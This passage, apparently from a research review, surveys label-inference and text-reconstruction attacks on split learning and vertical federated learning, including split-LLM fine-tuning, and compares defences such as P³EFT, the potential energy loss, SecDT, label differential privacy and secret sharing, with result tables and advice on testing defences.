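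The gradual clustering of activations mentioned earlier appears in their plots of DeBERTa-v2-XXL, which they fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The gradients also grouped by label. An adversary who finds two perfect groups only needs to learn which group is positive to know every label.

To measure the leakage, they attacked the activations with k-means, Sun and colleagues' spectral attack, and Li and colleagues' attack, which scores each sample by the length of its vector. This last attack was designed for gradients, but it also worked on activations. The "leak" in the table is the highest score any of the three attacks reached during training. The score is either a clustering accuracy or an AUC, and guessing between two classes gives about 50 on both.

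In QNLI, the model predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In MNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so chance accuracy is about 33%. Each cell gives the task accuracy, then the leak. P³EFT is Zmushko and colleagues' defence.

| Model and dataset | Frozen model, trained last layer | Ordinary LoRA | P³EFT |
|---|---|---|---|
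| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 82.9 / 53.9 | 96.9 / 99.1 | 96.5 / 62.6 |
| DeBERTa, QNLI | 72.6 / 51.5 | 96.0 / 99.1 | 95.6 / 74.6 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 49.2 / 34.2 | 91.9 / 91.5 | 86.9 / 37.4 |
| Flan-T5, SST-2 | 92.8 / 55.8 | 96.1 / 98.3 | 96.1 / 74.1 |
| Flan-T5, QNLI | 83.2 / 58.7 | 95.3 / 98.9 | 94.7 / 63.0 |
| Flan-T5, MNLI | 73.9 / 34.6 | 90.5 / 85.9 | 90.1 / 40.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, SST-2 | 94.6 / 59.1 | 97.4 / 99.3 | 95.8 / 68.9 |
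| LLaMA-2 7B, QNLI | 77.0 / 53.3 | 95.0 / 85.5 | 94.7 / 62.9 |

Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 on film reviews largely rearranged information that was already in the activations. Before fine-tuning, a linear layer trained on the client's labels could use the activations to classify 94.6% of reviews correctly, but the attacks, which have no labels, scored only 59.1. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy by less than 3 points, while the attacks' score rose by 40 points.

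However, the leak of 99.3 probably overstates how much the server learns from the joint training. The server has the reviews, and it could read them or ask a language model whether they are positive. The QNLI and MNLI labels can also be inferred from the text. Zmushko and colleagues motivate their work with advertising clicks and financial records, which a server often couldn't guess from the text, but they didn't test labels of that kind or compare the attacks with a classifier that uses only the text.

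### How P³EFT hides the labels

P³EFT protects the gradients and the activations separately. To protect the gradients, it uses the fact that backpropagation is linear in the gradient the client sends, as long as the text and the adapter weights stay the same. If the true gradient is $g$, the client can choose a large random vector $z$, send $g+z$ to one server and $g-z$ to another, and average their answers:

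$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{backprop}(g+z) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{backprop}(g-z) = \mathrm{backprop}(g).$$

Each server receives mostly noise, but training proceeds exactly as before. Zmushko and colleagues trained a classifier to predict labels from the disguised gradients. Its accuracy was at most 50.4% on new samples from two equally common classes.

A single server could add the two vectors and recover $g$. The client can instead split the gradient into several vectors and combine the server's results with secret weights. But if the server knows the client's last layer, the client needs as many vectors as the batch has samples to hide every label in a two-class task. The client must also prevent any one server from seeing the adapter before and after the same update, because the difference can reveal the gradient for the adapter's weights.

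To protect the activations, the client trains two adapters, and the server computes activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ for every text. The client combines them using a secret random vector $\xi$:

$$h' = \left(\tfrac12 + \xi\right)\odot h_1 + \left(\tfrac12 - \xi\right)\odot h_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. At each step the client also fits a linear classifier to each adapter's activations and then adjusts the adapters to make that classifier fail. The goal is for $h'$ to predict the label while $h_1$ and $h_2$ individually don't.

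P³EFT is at most 1.6 points less accurate than ordinary LoRA, except for DeBERTa on MNLI, where it is 5 points less accurate. It leaks much less than LoRA but still more than the frozen model. The leak also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points over three runs for DeBERTa on QNLI. For LLaMA-2 on film reviews, P³EFT is only 1.2 points more accurate than training the last layer alone, so a client worried about privacy might reasonably skip the adapter. On QNLI, however, the adapter adds almost 18 points.

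Most of the protection seems to come from the adversarial training rather than the secret mixing. With only one adapter, and therefore no mixing, DeBERTa reached 95.5% accuracy on film reviews with a leak of 62.9, close to the result with two adapters.

The mixing also has a weakness that the leak score doesn't measure. If the client's last layer computes $v\cdot h'$, then

$$v\cdot h' = \big(v\odot(\tfrac12+\xi)\big)\cdot h_1 + \big(v\odot(\tfrac12-\xi)\big)\cdot h_2,$$

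which is a linear function of $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. A server that runs both adapters and has enough labelled examples could therefore learn to predict the labels without knowing $\xi$. None of the three attacks uses labelled examples.

### Evidence on class labels is still thin

Later work has added little on inferring class labels from a language model's activations. *VFLAIR-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for split language models, includes two label inference attacks, both of which use gradients. The 2026 survey describes distance matching, clustering and model completion, but it doesn't mark any of them as designed for or tested on large language models. Fu and colleagues tested model completion on Yahoo Answers with BERT, a much smaller model than those people now fine-tune.

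The evidence that activations alone leak class labels therefore comes largely from three datasets with two or three classes each, and a reader could infer all the labels from the text. Zmushko and colleagues also tested only LoRA, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Their experiments don't cover a server in the U-shaped setting, which has to infer the class without seeing the text. Such a server might reconstruct the text and then infer the sentiment from it, but that wouldn't reveal a label like whether a patient later relapsed.

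### Recovering the training text

Evidence on next-token labels is stronger. In the U-shaped setting, a server attacking an image network has to train surrogates for the client's layers. With a language model, the server often has the original layers, because it supplied the model or can download it. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, argue that fine-tuning changes the client's layers too little to stop an attack. When they first fine-tuned those layers on computer code for 24,000 steps, their attack on another dataset did no worse than before.

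The simplest attack feeds the output of the server's middle layers into the public top model, which predicts the next token. *DualGuard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this could recover many labels during fine-tuning. But the predicted token may not be the one in the private text. After "The biopsy showed", the model might predict "no" when the next word in the record is "melanoma".

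The activations at the first cut contain more direct evidence, because the client computes them from the actual text. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that language models almost always turn different texts into different activations. So in principle the activations determine the text even before fine-tuning, although noise or rounding could blur the differences.

In Chen and colleagues' attack, the server runs its own texts through the public bottom model and trains a small decoder to turn the activations back into tokens. It then applies the decoder to the client's activations and adjusts the result until the public bottom model produces nearly the same activations from it. Neither step needs gradients. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for LLaMA-2 7B when the client kept the first six blocks of layers. ROUGE-L measures how much of the text the attack recovers in the right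 order, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Private text | Decoder alone | With activation matching | Using gradients too |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Computer code | 65.1 | 86.9 | 92.6 |
| Maths problems | 85.4 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 82.8 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Wikipedia articles | 95.9 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Gradients add less than 6 points once the server has matched the activations. The decoder was trained on the same news collection with names and dates replaced, so the first row favours the attack. Code was the hardest for the attack, but a decoder trained on code scored 95.8 without any matching.

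### Recovering the model's replies

The best-documented attack that doesn't use gradients targets the replies a model generates after fine-tuning. These replies consist of next tokens that the client wants to keep private, though they aren't training labels. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) tested the attack in *From Prompts to Responses* on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The client kept the first four and last four layers.

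The client feeds each generated token back through its first layers to produce the next one, so nearly the whole reply passes both cuts. The attack uses them as follows:

1. The server feeds the output of its middle layers into the public top model to get a first guess at the reply.
2. It trains a decoder on 50 texts and uses it to guess the prompt from the activations at the first cut.
3. It refines both guesses in blocks of 50 tokens until the public bottom model reproduces the observed activations. Working in order is possible because a token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens.

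The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how much two texts overlap in short runs of words and equal 1 for identical texts. The ranges cover the three models.

| Dataset | Reply, first step only | Reply, full attack | Prompt, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 0.80–0.86 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.84–0.88 |
| Medical questions | 0.47–0.52 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.93–0.95 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.86–1.00 |

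The first step needs no extra data or training, and it works better on replies than on training text because the model generated the reply's tokens. The full attack is a little less realistic, since the 50 texts came from the client's own training set. Keeping more layers protected the client only partly. When the client kept six layers at each end instead of three, the score for financial replies fell from 0.95 to 0.83 with the smallest model.

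Adding noise at the first cut did not hinder the first step on the financial data. Gu and colleagues had more success by training the client's layers to behave differently from the public ones. This reduced the first step's score almost to zero in seven of nine tests, but the score still reached 0.35 and 0.76 in the other two.

Protecting the activations isn't enough during training, because the gradients can also leak information. In *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, Politis and Pappas (2026) studied a system that used decoy rows to hide the real data. Its activations passed a privacy test, but the gradients it returned were exactly zero for the decoy rows, which exposed the real rows in all 4,096 batches of every run.

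## Which defences reduce the leakage, and what do they cost?

A label holder's defences against leakage depend on who computes the activations. In the vertical setting, the clinic computes them, so the hospital, which holds the labels, can only influence how the bottom model learns. It can do this by changing the loss, the gradients it returns, the labels it trains on, or where the model is split.

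In the U-shaped setting, the hospital computes the activations at the first cut and can alter them before sending them. The activations at the second cut usually separate the classes better, but the server computes them, so the hospital's influence on them is mostly indirect.

### Why disguising the gradients is not enough

One common defence adds random noise to the gradients, and another, gradient compression, sends only their largest entries. Both target attacks that infer labels from gradients. A bottom model that learns the task from the altered gradients will still separate the classes.

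Suppose the useful part of each gradient moves two classes apart by 0.1, and the noise adds a random movement with a standard deviation of 1. In a single step, the noise hides the useful part. After 10,000 steps, the useful parts add up to 1,000, while the noise partly cancels out and adds up to about 100. Much stronger noise would stop the bottom model from separating the classes, but the top model would then have to make up for its poor training.

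Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*, survey experiments in which gradient compression made the model worse without protecting the labels well. They explain that the largest entries of a gradient are often the most closely related to the label.

Even perfect protection of the gradients wouldn't stop the activations from leaking labels. Zmushko and colleagues can disguise a language model's gradients without changing the training, but the activations still separate by label as they would without the disguise, so their method needs a second defence.

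### Pushing activations towards the boundary

The top model makes its predictions from the activations, so the hospital can't remove all label information from them without ruining its own predictions. Zheng and colleagues instead rely on the hospital having far more labels than the adversary. They try to arrange the activations so that the boundary between classes is easy to learn from thousands of labels but hard to learn from a few.

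Suppose all activations lie on a circle, with melanomas on the right half and harmless lesions on the left. An adversary with few labels estimates a boundary that is tilted by 10 degrees. If each class sits near the middle of its half, the tilt causes no errors. If the classes are spread evenly over their halves, the adversary mislabels 5.6% of the patients. If all activations lie within 10 degrees of the true boundary, equally many at each end, the adversary mislabels half of the patients, while the hospital, which knows the boundary, still labels every patient correctly.

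To push activations towards the boundary, Zheng and colleagues add a penalty modelled on the repulsion between like electric charges. They call it the potential energy loss:

$$L' = L + \alpha \sum_c \sum_{\substack{z, z' \in Z_c \\ z \neq z'}} \frac{1}{\theta(z, z')}.$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $Z_c$ contains the activations in the batch with label $c$, and $\theta(z, z')$ is the angle between two of them in radians. Two melanoma activations 0.1 radians apart contribute 10 to the inner sum, and two that are 1.5 radians apart contribute about 0.67. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repulsion. The hospital has both the activations and the labels, so it can compute the penalty and include its effect in the gradients it returns.

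The method also uses layer normalisation, which places all activations on a sphere. Without it, the network could lower the penalty by moving the activations further and further from the origin while keeping the classes well separated.

On handwritten digits, this made the angles between activations close to 90 degrees, whether or not the two samples had the same label. It may seem surprising that the top model can still tell the classes apart. Suppose activations have length 1 and 128 dimensions, and that melanomas have the value 0.1 along one direction and harmless lesions have −0.1. Everything else is random. Two melanomas are then 89.4 degrees apart on average, and a melanoma and a harmless lesion are 90.6 degrees apart. The hospital has learned which direction matters and only needs to check the sign. An adversary could average its labelled examples of each class and choose the average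 that points in the more similar direction:

| Labelled examples per class | Adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 40 | 85% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the penalty while training a network to distinguish zeros from ones. With 128-dimensional activations, the attack stayed below 90% accuracy even with 40 labelled examples per class. With four dimensions, it reached nearly 100% with ten examples per class. The defence therefore seems to need fairly wide activations. However, extra dimensions slightly helped clustering and adversaries with five or fewer examples per class, but Zheng and colleagues do not explain why.

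### How well the potential energy loss works

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on three image datasets and one text dataset, DBpedia. They placed the cut at the last layer, where protection is hardest, and gave the adversary between 1 and 32 labelled examples per class. For the main results, they plot attack accuracy against task accuracy, which is the complete network's accuracy on new samples. The plots cover task accuracies of roughly 96–98% on MNIST, 85–91% on Fashion-MNIST, 80–89% on CIFAR-10 and 95–99% on DBpedia.

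At the same task accuracy, the attack was less accurate against the potential energy loss than against either of the two defences used for comparison. At many settings, the adversary did no better than it would have by training a model from scratch on the same few labels. Clustering the protected activations was also less accurate than clustering the raw inputs on all four datasets. Stronger protection usually lowered task accuracy, so the hospital still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

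An adversary in the vertical setting can also attack earlier layers of its bottom model. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this worked better than attacking the protected output but much worse than attacking an undefended network.

The attacks in these tests were weaker than some described earlier. The adversary trained a new top model on its labelled examples alone, whereas Fu and colleagues' model completion also uses unlabelled samples. Zheng and colleagues also measured the attacks only on new samples, although several undefended networks leaked far more about their training samples.

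They state that their method protects only predictions made after training, since gradients can still reveal labels during training. The penalty might even make this leakage worse, because it pushes each activation away from others with the same label. The clinic knows every activation in the batch, so it could try to work out from the returned gradient which ones are being pushed apart, and therefore which patients share a diagnosis.

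### Reducing the distance correlation

Sun and colleagues, who designed the spectral attack, proposed a different penalty. It measures whether samples with different labels also tend to have distant activations. For each pair of samples in a batch, the hospital computes the distance between their activations and the distance between their labels, which is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. It then adjusts each table of distances by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average. With $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ for the adjusted distances, the penalty is

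$$L_{\mathrm{dcor}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

If four activations lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the first two come from melanomas and the last two from harmless lesions, the penalty is 0.83. It falls to 0.28 if the melanomas are at 0 and 3 and the harmless lesions at 1 and 2. A top model with enough layers can still learn that the outer positions mean melanoma, but an adversary who classifies patients by comparing them with one labelled example of each class will make mistakes.

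But the spectral attack can easily separate the two classes in the second arrangement, because it scores each activation by its distance from the overall average. Both melanomas are 1.5 from the average, and both harmless lesions are 0.5 from it. A lower penalty therefore doesn't guarantee better protection against every attack. Reducing the distance correlation to zero would remove all the label information, but then the top model could do no better than guessing.

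In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, this penalty gave a worse trade-off between task accuracy and attack accuracy than the potential energy loss. Changing its weight had no visible effect on some datasets, and training sometimes failed to converge at the largest weight. Many pairs of MNIST digits from the same class still had activations pointing in almost the same direction. The penalty seemed to break each class into several clusters, so an attacker could still use one labelled example to infer the labels of many of its neighbours.

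### Training on altered labels

Another group of defences trains the network on artificial labels and converts its predictions back to real labels. *LabObf* (2024) replaces each label with a pair of soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes. On four datasets, this reduced the success of label inference attacks by at most a little over 15%, and it slowed training.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Fake Labels*, describe a method called SecDT that divides the real classes into a larger number of invented ones. For example, the hospital could use six classes and secretly assign 2, 3 and 6 to melanoma and 1, 4 and 5 to harmless lesions. Before training, it gives each patient a random class from the correct group. To make a prediction, it adds up the probabilities within each group:

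| Invented class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real class | Harmless | Melanoma | Melanoma | Harmless | Harmless | Melanoma |
| Predicted probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The most likely invented class represents "harmless", but melanoma has the higher total probability, 0.60, so the hospital predicts melanoma. SecDT also scales all gradients in a batch to the same length, and it adds noise to the labels to hide the number of invented classes.

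This defence should protect training samples better than new ones. If the network memorises the invented labels, it may divide the training melanomas into three groups, and an adversary with one labelled melanoma can identify only one group. But nothing in a new photograph indicates which of the three classes the hospital would have chosen. On average, training pushes all melanomas towards the same three classes and away from the others, so the activations of new melanomas may still be close together.

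Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested SecDT against two gradient attacks, as well as the spectral attack and model completion. They report that it lowered the attacks' AUC much more than other defences did, without greatly harming task performance. The reduction they give for the advertising dataset Avazu, about 0.45, probably reflects the gradient attacks. When Sun and colleagues ran the spectral attack on Avazu without a defence, its AUC was 0.726. A reduction of 0.45 would leave it at about 0.27, and an adversary could get 0.73 by reversing the ranking.

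### Label differential privacy

Random changes to the labels can provide a formal guarantee called label differential privacy. Under this guarantee, changing one person's label can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean stronger privacy. A simple way to achieve it is randomised response. With $C$ classes, the hospital keeps each label with probability

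$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + C - 1}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other classes at random. It then trains only on these noisy labels.

With two classes and $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, the hospital keeps 75% of the labels and flips 25%. If 30 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, about 22 of them and 243 patients with harmless lesions are labelled "melanoma". Even if an adversary saw every noisy label, only 8.5% of the patients labelled "melanoma" would have it.

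The network can still learn to recognise melanomas, because the noise is added to each lesion's label independently. Suppose every lesion with a certain appearance is a melanoma. About 75% of them keep the correct label, so a well-trained network gives each one about a 75% probability of being a melanoma. Their activations can still form a group, and one labelled example may reveal the true diagnosis of the whole group. Randomised response limits how much the network can reveal about one patient's recorded label beyond what can be inferred from the photograph, but Wu and colleagues showed that it doesn't limit the accuracy of an attack that predicts the diagnosis from the photograph.

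The limit is useful when a photograph leaves two diagnoses equally likely. An adversary who recovered the patient's noisy label would then be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing.

Zheng and colleagues used random label flips as a baseline and found that they protected poorly against clustering. But they flipped only 1% to 16% of the labels. On a dataset with ten classes, this corresponds to $\varepsilon$ between about 6.8 and 3.9 if each flipped label is drawn evenly from the other nine classes. At 3.9, changing one label can still make an outcome almost 50 times as likely, so their results don't show how stronger noise would affect the attack or the task.

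### Moving the cut towards the input

The hospital can train fewer layers on the clinic's side by placing the cut earlier. Liu and colleagues proposed this in their 2026 critique of label inference attacks. They moved the cut from the second-to-last layer to the fifth-to-last and kept the total number of layers the same. The table gives their results, as percentages, for model completion with one feature-holding party.

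| Dataset | Task accuracy, latest cut | Task accuracy, earliest cut | Attack, second-to-last layer | Third-to-last | Fourth-to-last | Fifth-to-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 43.2 | 40.6 | 33.6 | 29.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 52.8 | 41.2 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.8 | 88.9 | 83.9 | 81.0 | 73.5 | 64.5 |
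| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 72.3 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 64.7 |

The attack became less accurate at every step on every dataset. But after the cut moved by three layers, model completion still labelled almost 94% of the digits and nearly two thirds of the house numbers and traffic signs correctly. Random guessing would get 10% right on the first four datasets and about 2% on the traffic signs if all signs were equally common. These figures contradict the claim in Liu and colleagues' introduction that moving the cut by three layers reduces attacks to random guessing.

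Moving the cut usually reduced the accuracy of clustering more than that of model completion. On house numbers, moving it by one layer reduced clustering accuracy from 73.0% to 40.6%. Even after a move of three layers, clustering accuracy came close to chance only on CINIC-10.

Cutting the network earlier had almost no effect on task accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a slight improvement, but the differences in their table are smaller than the variation between their training runs. The earlier cut made both attacks less accurate at every network width and depth they tried. It also helped when they combined it with gradient noise, gradient clipping, gradient compression and two kinds of altered labels.

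Moving the cut closer to the input protects the hospital's labels. This defence is described as "zero-overhead" because the network as a whole needs no extra computation, but the hospital has to run more of the network. Activations near the input also preserve more of the clinic's photographs, so the hospital may find it easier to reconstruct them.

The effect also depends on the data. When the adversary had only one layer, Fu and colleagues' active attack still worked on advertising clicks but nearly failed on CIFAR-10. In the U-shaped setting, the hospital would have to keep more layers after the second cut, and a moderate increase may not be enough, because PCAT still inferred over 90% of labels on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the client kept the last two layers.

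### Noise, rotations and projections

In the U-shaped setting, the hospital can add noise to its activations. This can reduce the accuracy of an adversary with few labels more than it reduces accuracy on the task. In the earlier example with 128 dimensions and class means 6 apart, doubling the variance raises the error of matching to a single reference from 20% to 33%, while the error with exact class means rises only from 0.13% to 1.7%. But clustering can average out much of the noise, which would bring the server's error close to 1.7%.

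The hospital might instead multiply every activation by a secret rotation matrix $Q$, or put its entries in a secret order. Such matrices satisfy $Q^{\top}Q = I$, so for any two activations

$$\lVert Qz - Qz' \rVert^2 = (z - z')^{\top} Q^{\top} Q (z - z') = \lVert z - z' \rVert^2 .$$

All pairwise distances stay exactly the same, so k-means produces the same groups from the same starting samples, and a server that has the diagnoses for some activations gets the same nearest matches.

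A secret rotation $Q$ would stop a server from directly using reference activations it computes with a public copy of the bottom model. But if the activations are $d$-dimensional, the server could calculate $Q$ from $d$ linearly independent pairs of original and rotated activations. A different rotation for every patient would hide the groups, but the server's layers would have no consistent input to learn from.

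Random projections also roughly preserve distances. They replace $d$ numbers with $k$ random combinations of them, where $k < d$. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a $k$ proportional to $\log n / \epsilon^2$ is enough to preserve all squared distances among $n$ points to within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ with high probability, after rescaling. Reducing 4,096 numbers to 128 typically changes a squared distance by about 12%. If the squared distance is 4 between two melanomas and 36 between a melanoma and a harmless lesion, the projection will rarely mix up the two classes. It may blur classes whose distances differ by only a few percent.

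*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) uses such a projection to save bandwidth and make private images harder to reconstruct. Sending 8 to 32 times fewer numbers reduced the structural similarity between SDAR's reconstructions and the original CIFAR-10 images by 37% to 58%. The network's accuracy, originally 87.2%, fell by about 3% to 6% of that value, depending on the version.

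They did not test label inference, and they list clustering attacks among the threats that LightSplit doesn't address. They ran SDAR in the U-shaped setting, where it also infers labels, but reported only image quality. An optional part of their method could even help an adversary. It adds the penalty

$$L_{\mathrm{WCC}} = \sum_c \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert \tilde z_i - \mu_c \rVert^2 ,$$

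where $S_c$ is the set of samples of class $c$ in the batch, $\tilde z_i$ is a projected activation and $\mu_c$ is the average for the class. This pulls samples of the same class together, which makes individual photographs harder to reconstruct but should make their labels easier to infer. The potential energy loss does the opposite. A client that needs both kinds of privacy can't assume that protection against reconstruction also protects its labels.

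### Secret sharing

Cryptography can hide both the activations and the distances between them. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) uses function secret sharing in the U-shaped setting. The client adds a random number, called a mask, to each value it sends to two servers. Each server holds one share of the computation and returns a partial result, and the client combines the two results.

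Suppose all values are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and sums wrap around to 0 after 99. Adding masks of 62 and 15 to two similar activations, 7 and 8, gives 69 and 23. If the client chooses each mask at random and never reuses it, every masked value is equally likely, so clustering the masked values reveals nothing.

This protection is expensive. For the smaller of their two networks, Khan and colleagues report:

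| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, secret sharing | Training time, ordinary | Training time, secret sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 97.2% | 1.4 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7% | 79.2% | 1.5 minutes | 362 minutes |
| CIFAR | 65.8% | 45.8% | 1.2 minutes | 570 minutes |

Training took between about 120 and 475 times as long, and the client and servers exchanged two to four times as much data. The loss of accuracy on CIFAR may be avoidable even with secret sharing. AriaNN, an older system that applies secret sharing to the entire network, reached 65.6% in the same comparison but took 2,234 minutes.

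Khan and colleagues support their claim about label privacy with a proof and don't measure the accuracy of any attack on the protected system. Their security argument holds only if the two servers never cooperate, because together they could recover the hidden values. Secret sharing also doesn't hide a prediction from whoever receives it.

This design wouldn't stop the clinic from inferring labels in the vertical setting, because the clinic computes its own activations. As long as it has a readable copy of the trained bottom model, it can cluster the model's output on its own computer. To prevent this, the parties would have to hide the bottom model's weights and activations from the clinic as well.

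### How to test a defence

A defence may appear effective because researchers tested it against an attack that it happens to disrupt. They should therefore assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, though not its secret keys or random choices, and can adapt the attack accordingly.

| Defence | A test that could be misleading | An attack to try as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise or compression | Reading labels from gradients | Clustering the activations after training |
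| Potential energy loss | Training a top model on a few labels | Adding unlabelled samples, reading earlier layers and using gradients from training |
| Distance-correlation penalty | Matching to one reference per class | The spectral attack, or k-means with several clusters per class |
| Invented classes | K-means with one cluster per real class | Trying different numbers of clusters and merging them with a few labels |
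| Secret rotation | References from a public bottom model | Clustering the rotated activations directly |
| Earlier cut | Clustering the bottom model's output | Model completion, or a pre-trained model applied to the activations |

Researchers should also vary the number of labels the adversary has. In the example with 128-dimensional activations, the defence looks very effective against an adversary with one label per class but useless against one with 1,000. Liu, Lou and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of auxiliary data for every attack that uses it and giving competing attacks the same data. For a hospital with rare diagnoses, a realistic test would draw the known labels from random patients instead of using the same number from each class.

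Researchers should report task accuracy alongside attack accuracy for each setting of the defence, since a hospital can always reduce leakage by training a worse network. They should measure both on new samples and also run the attack on the training samples, because the results can differ. SecDT might hide a training patient's diagnosis while leaving new patients' diagnoses exposed. Conversely, an attack may predict new patients' diagnoses no better than a model trained on the photographs alone, even though the same bottom model reveals the recorded diagnoses of unusual patients in the training data.
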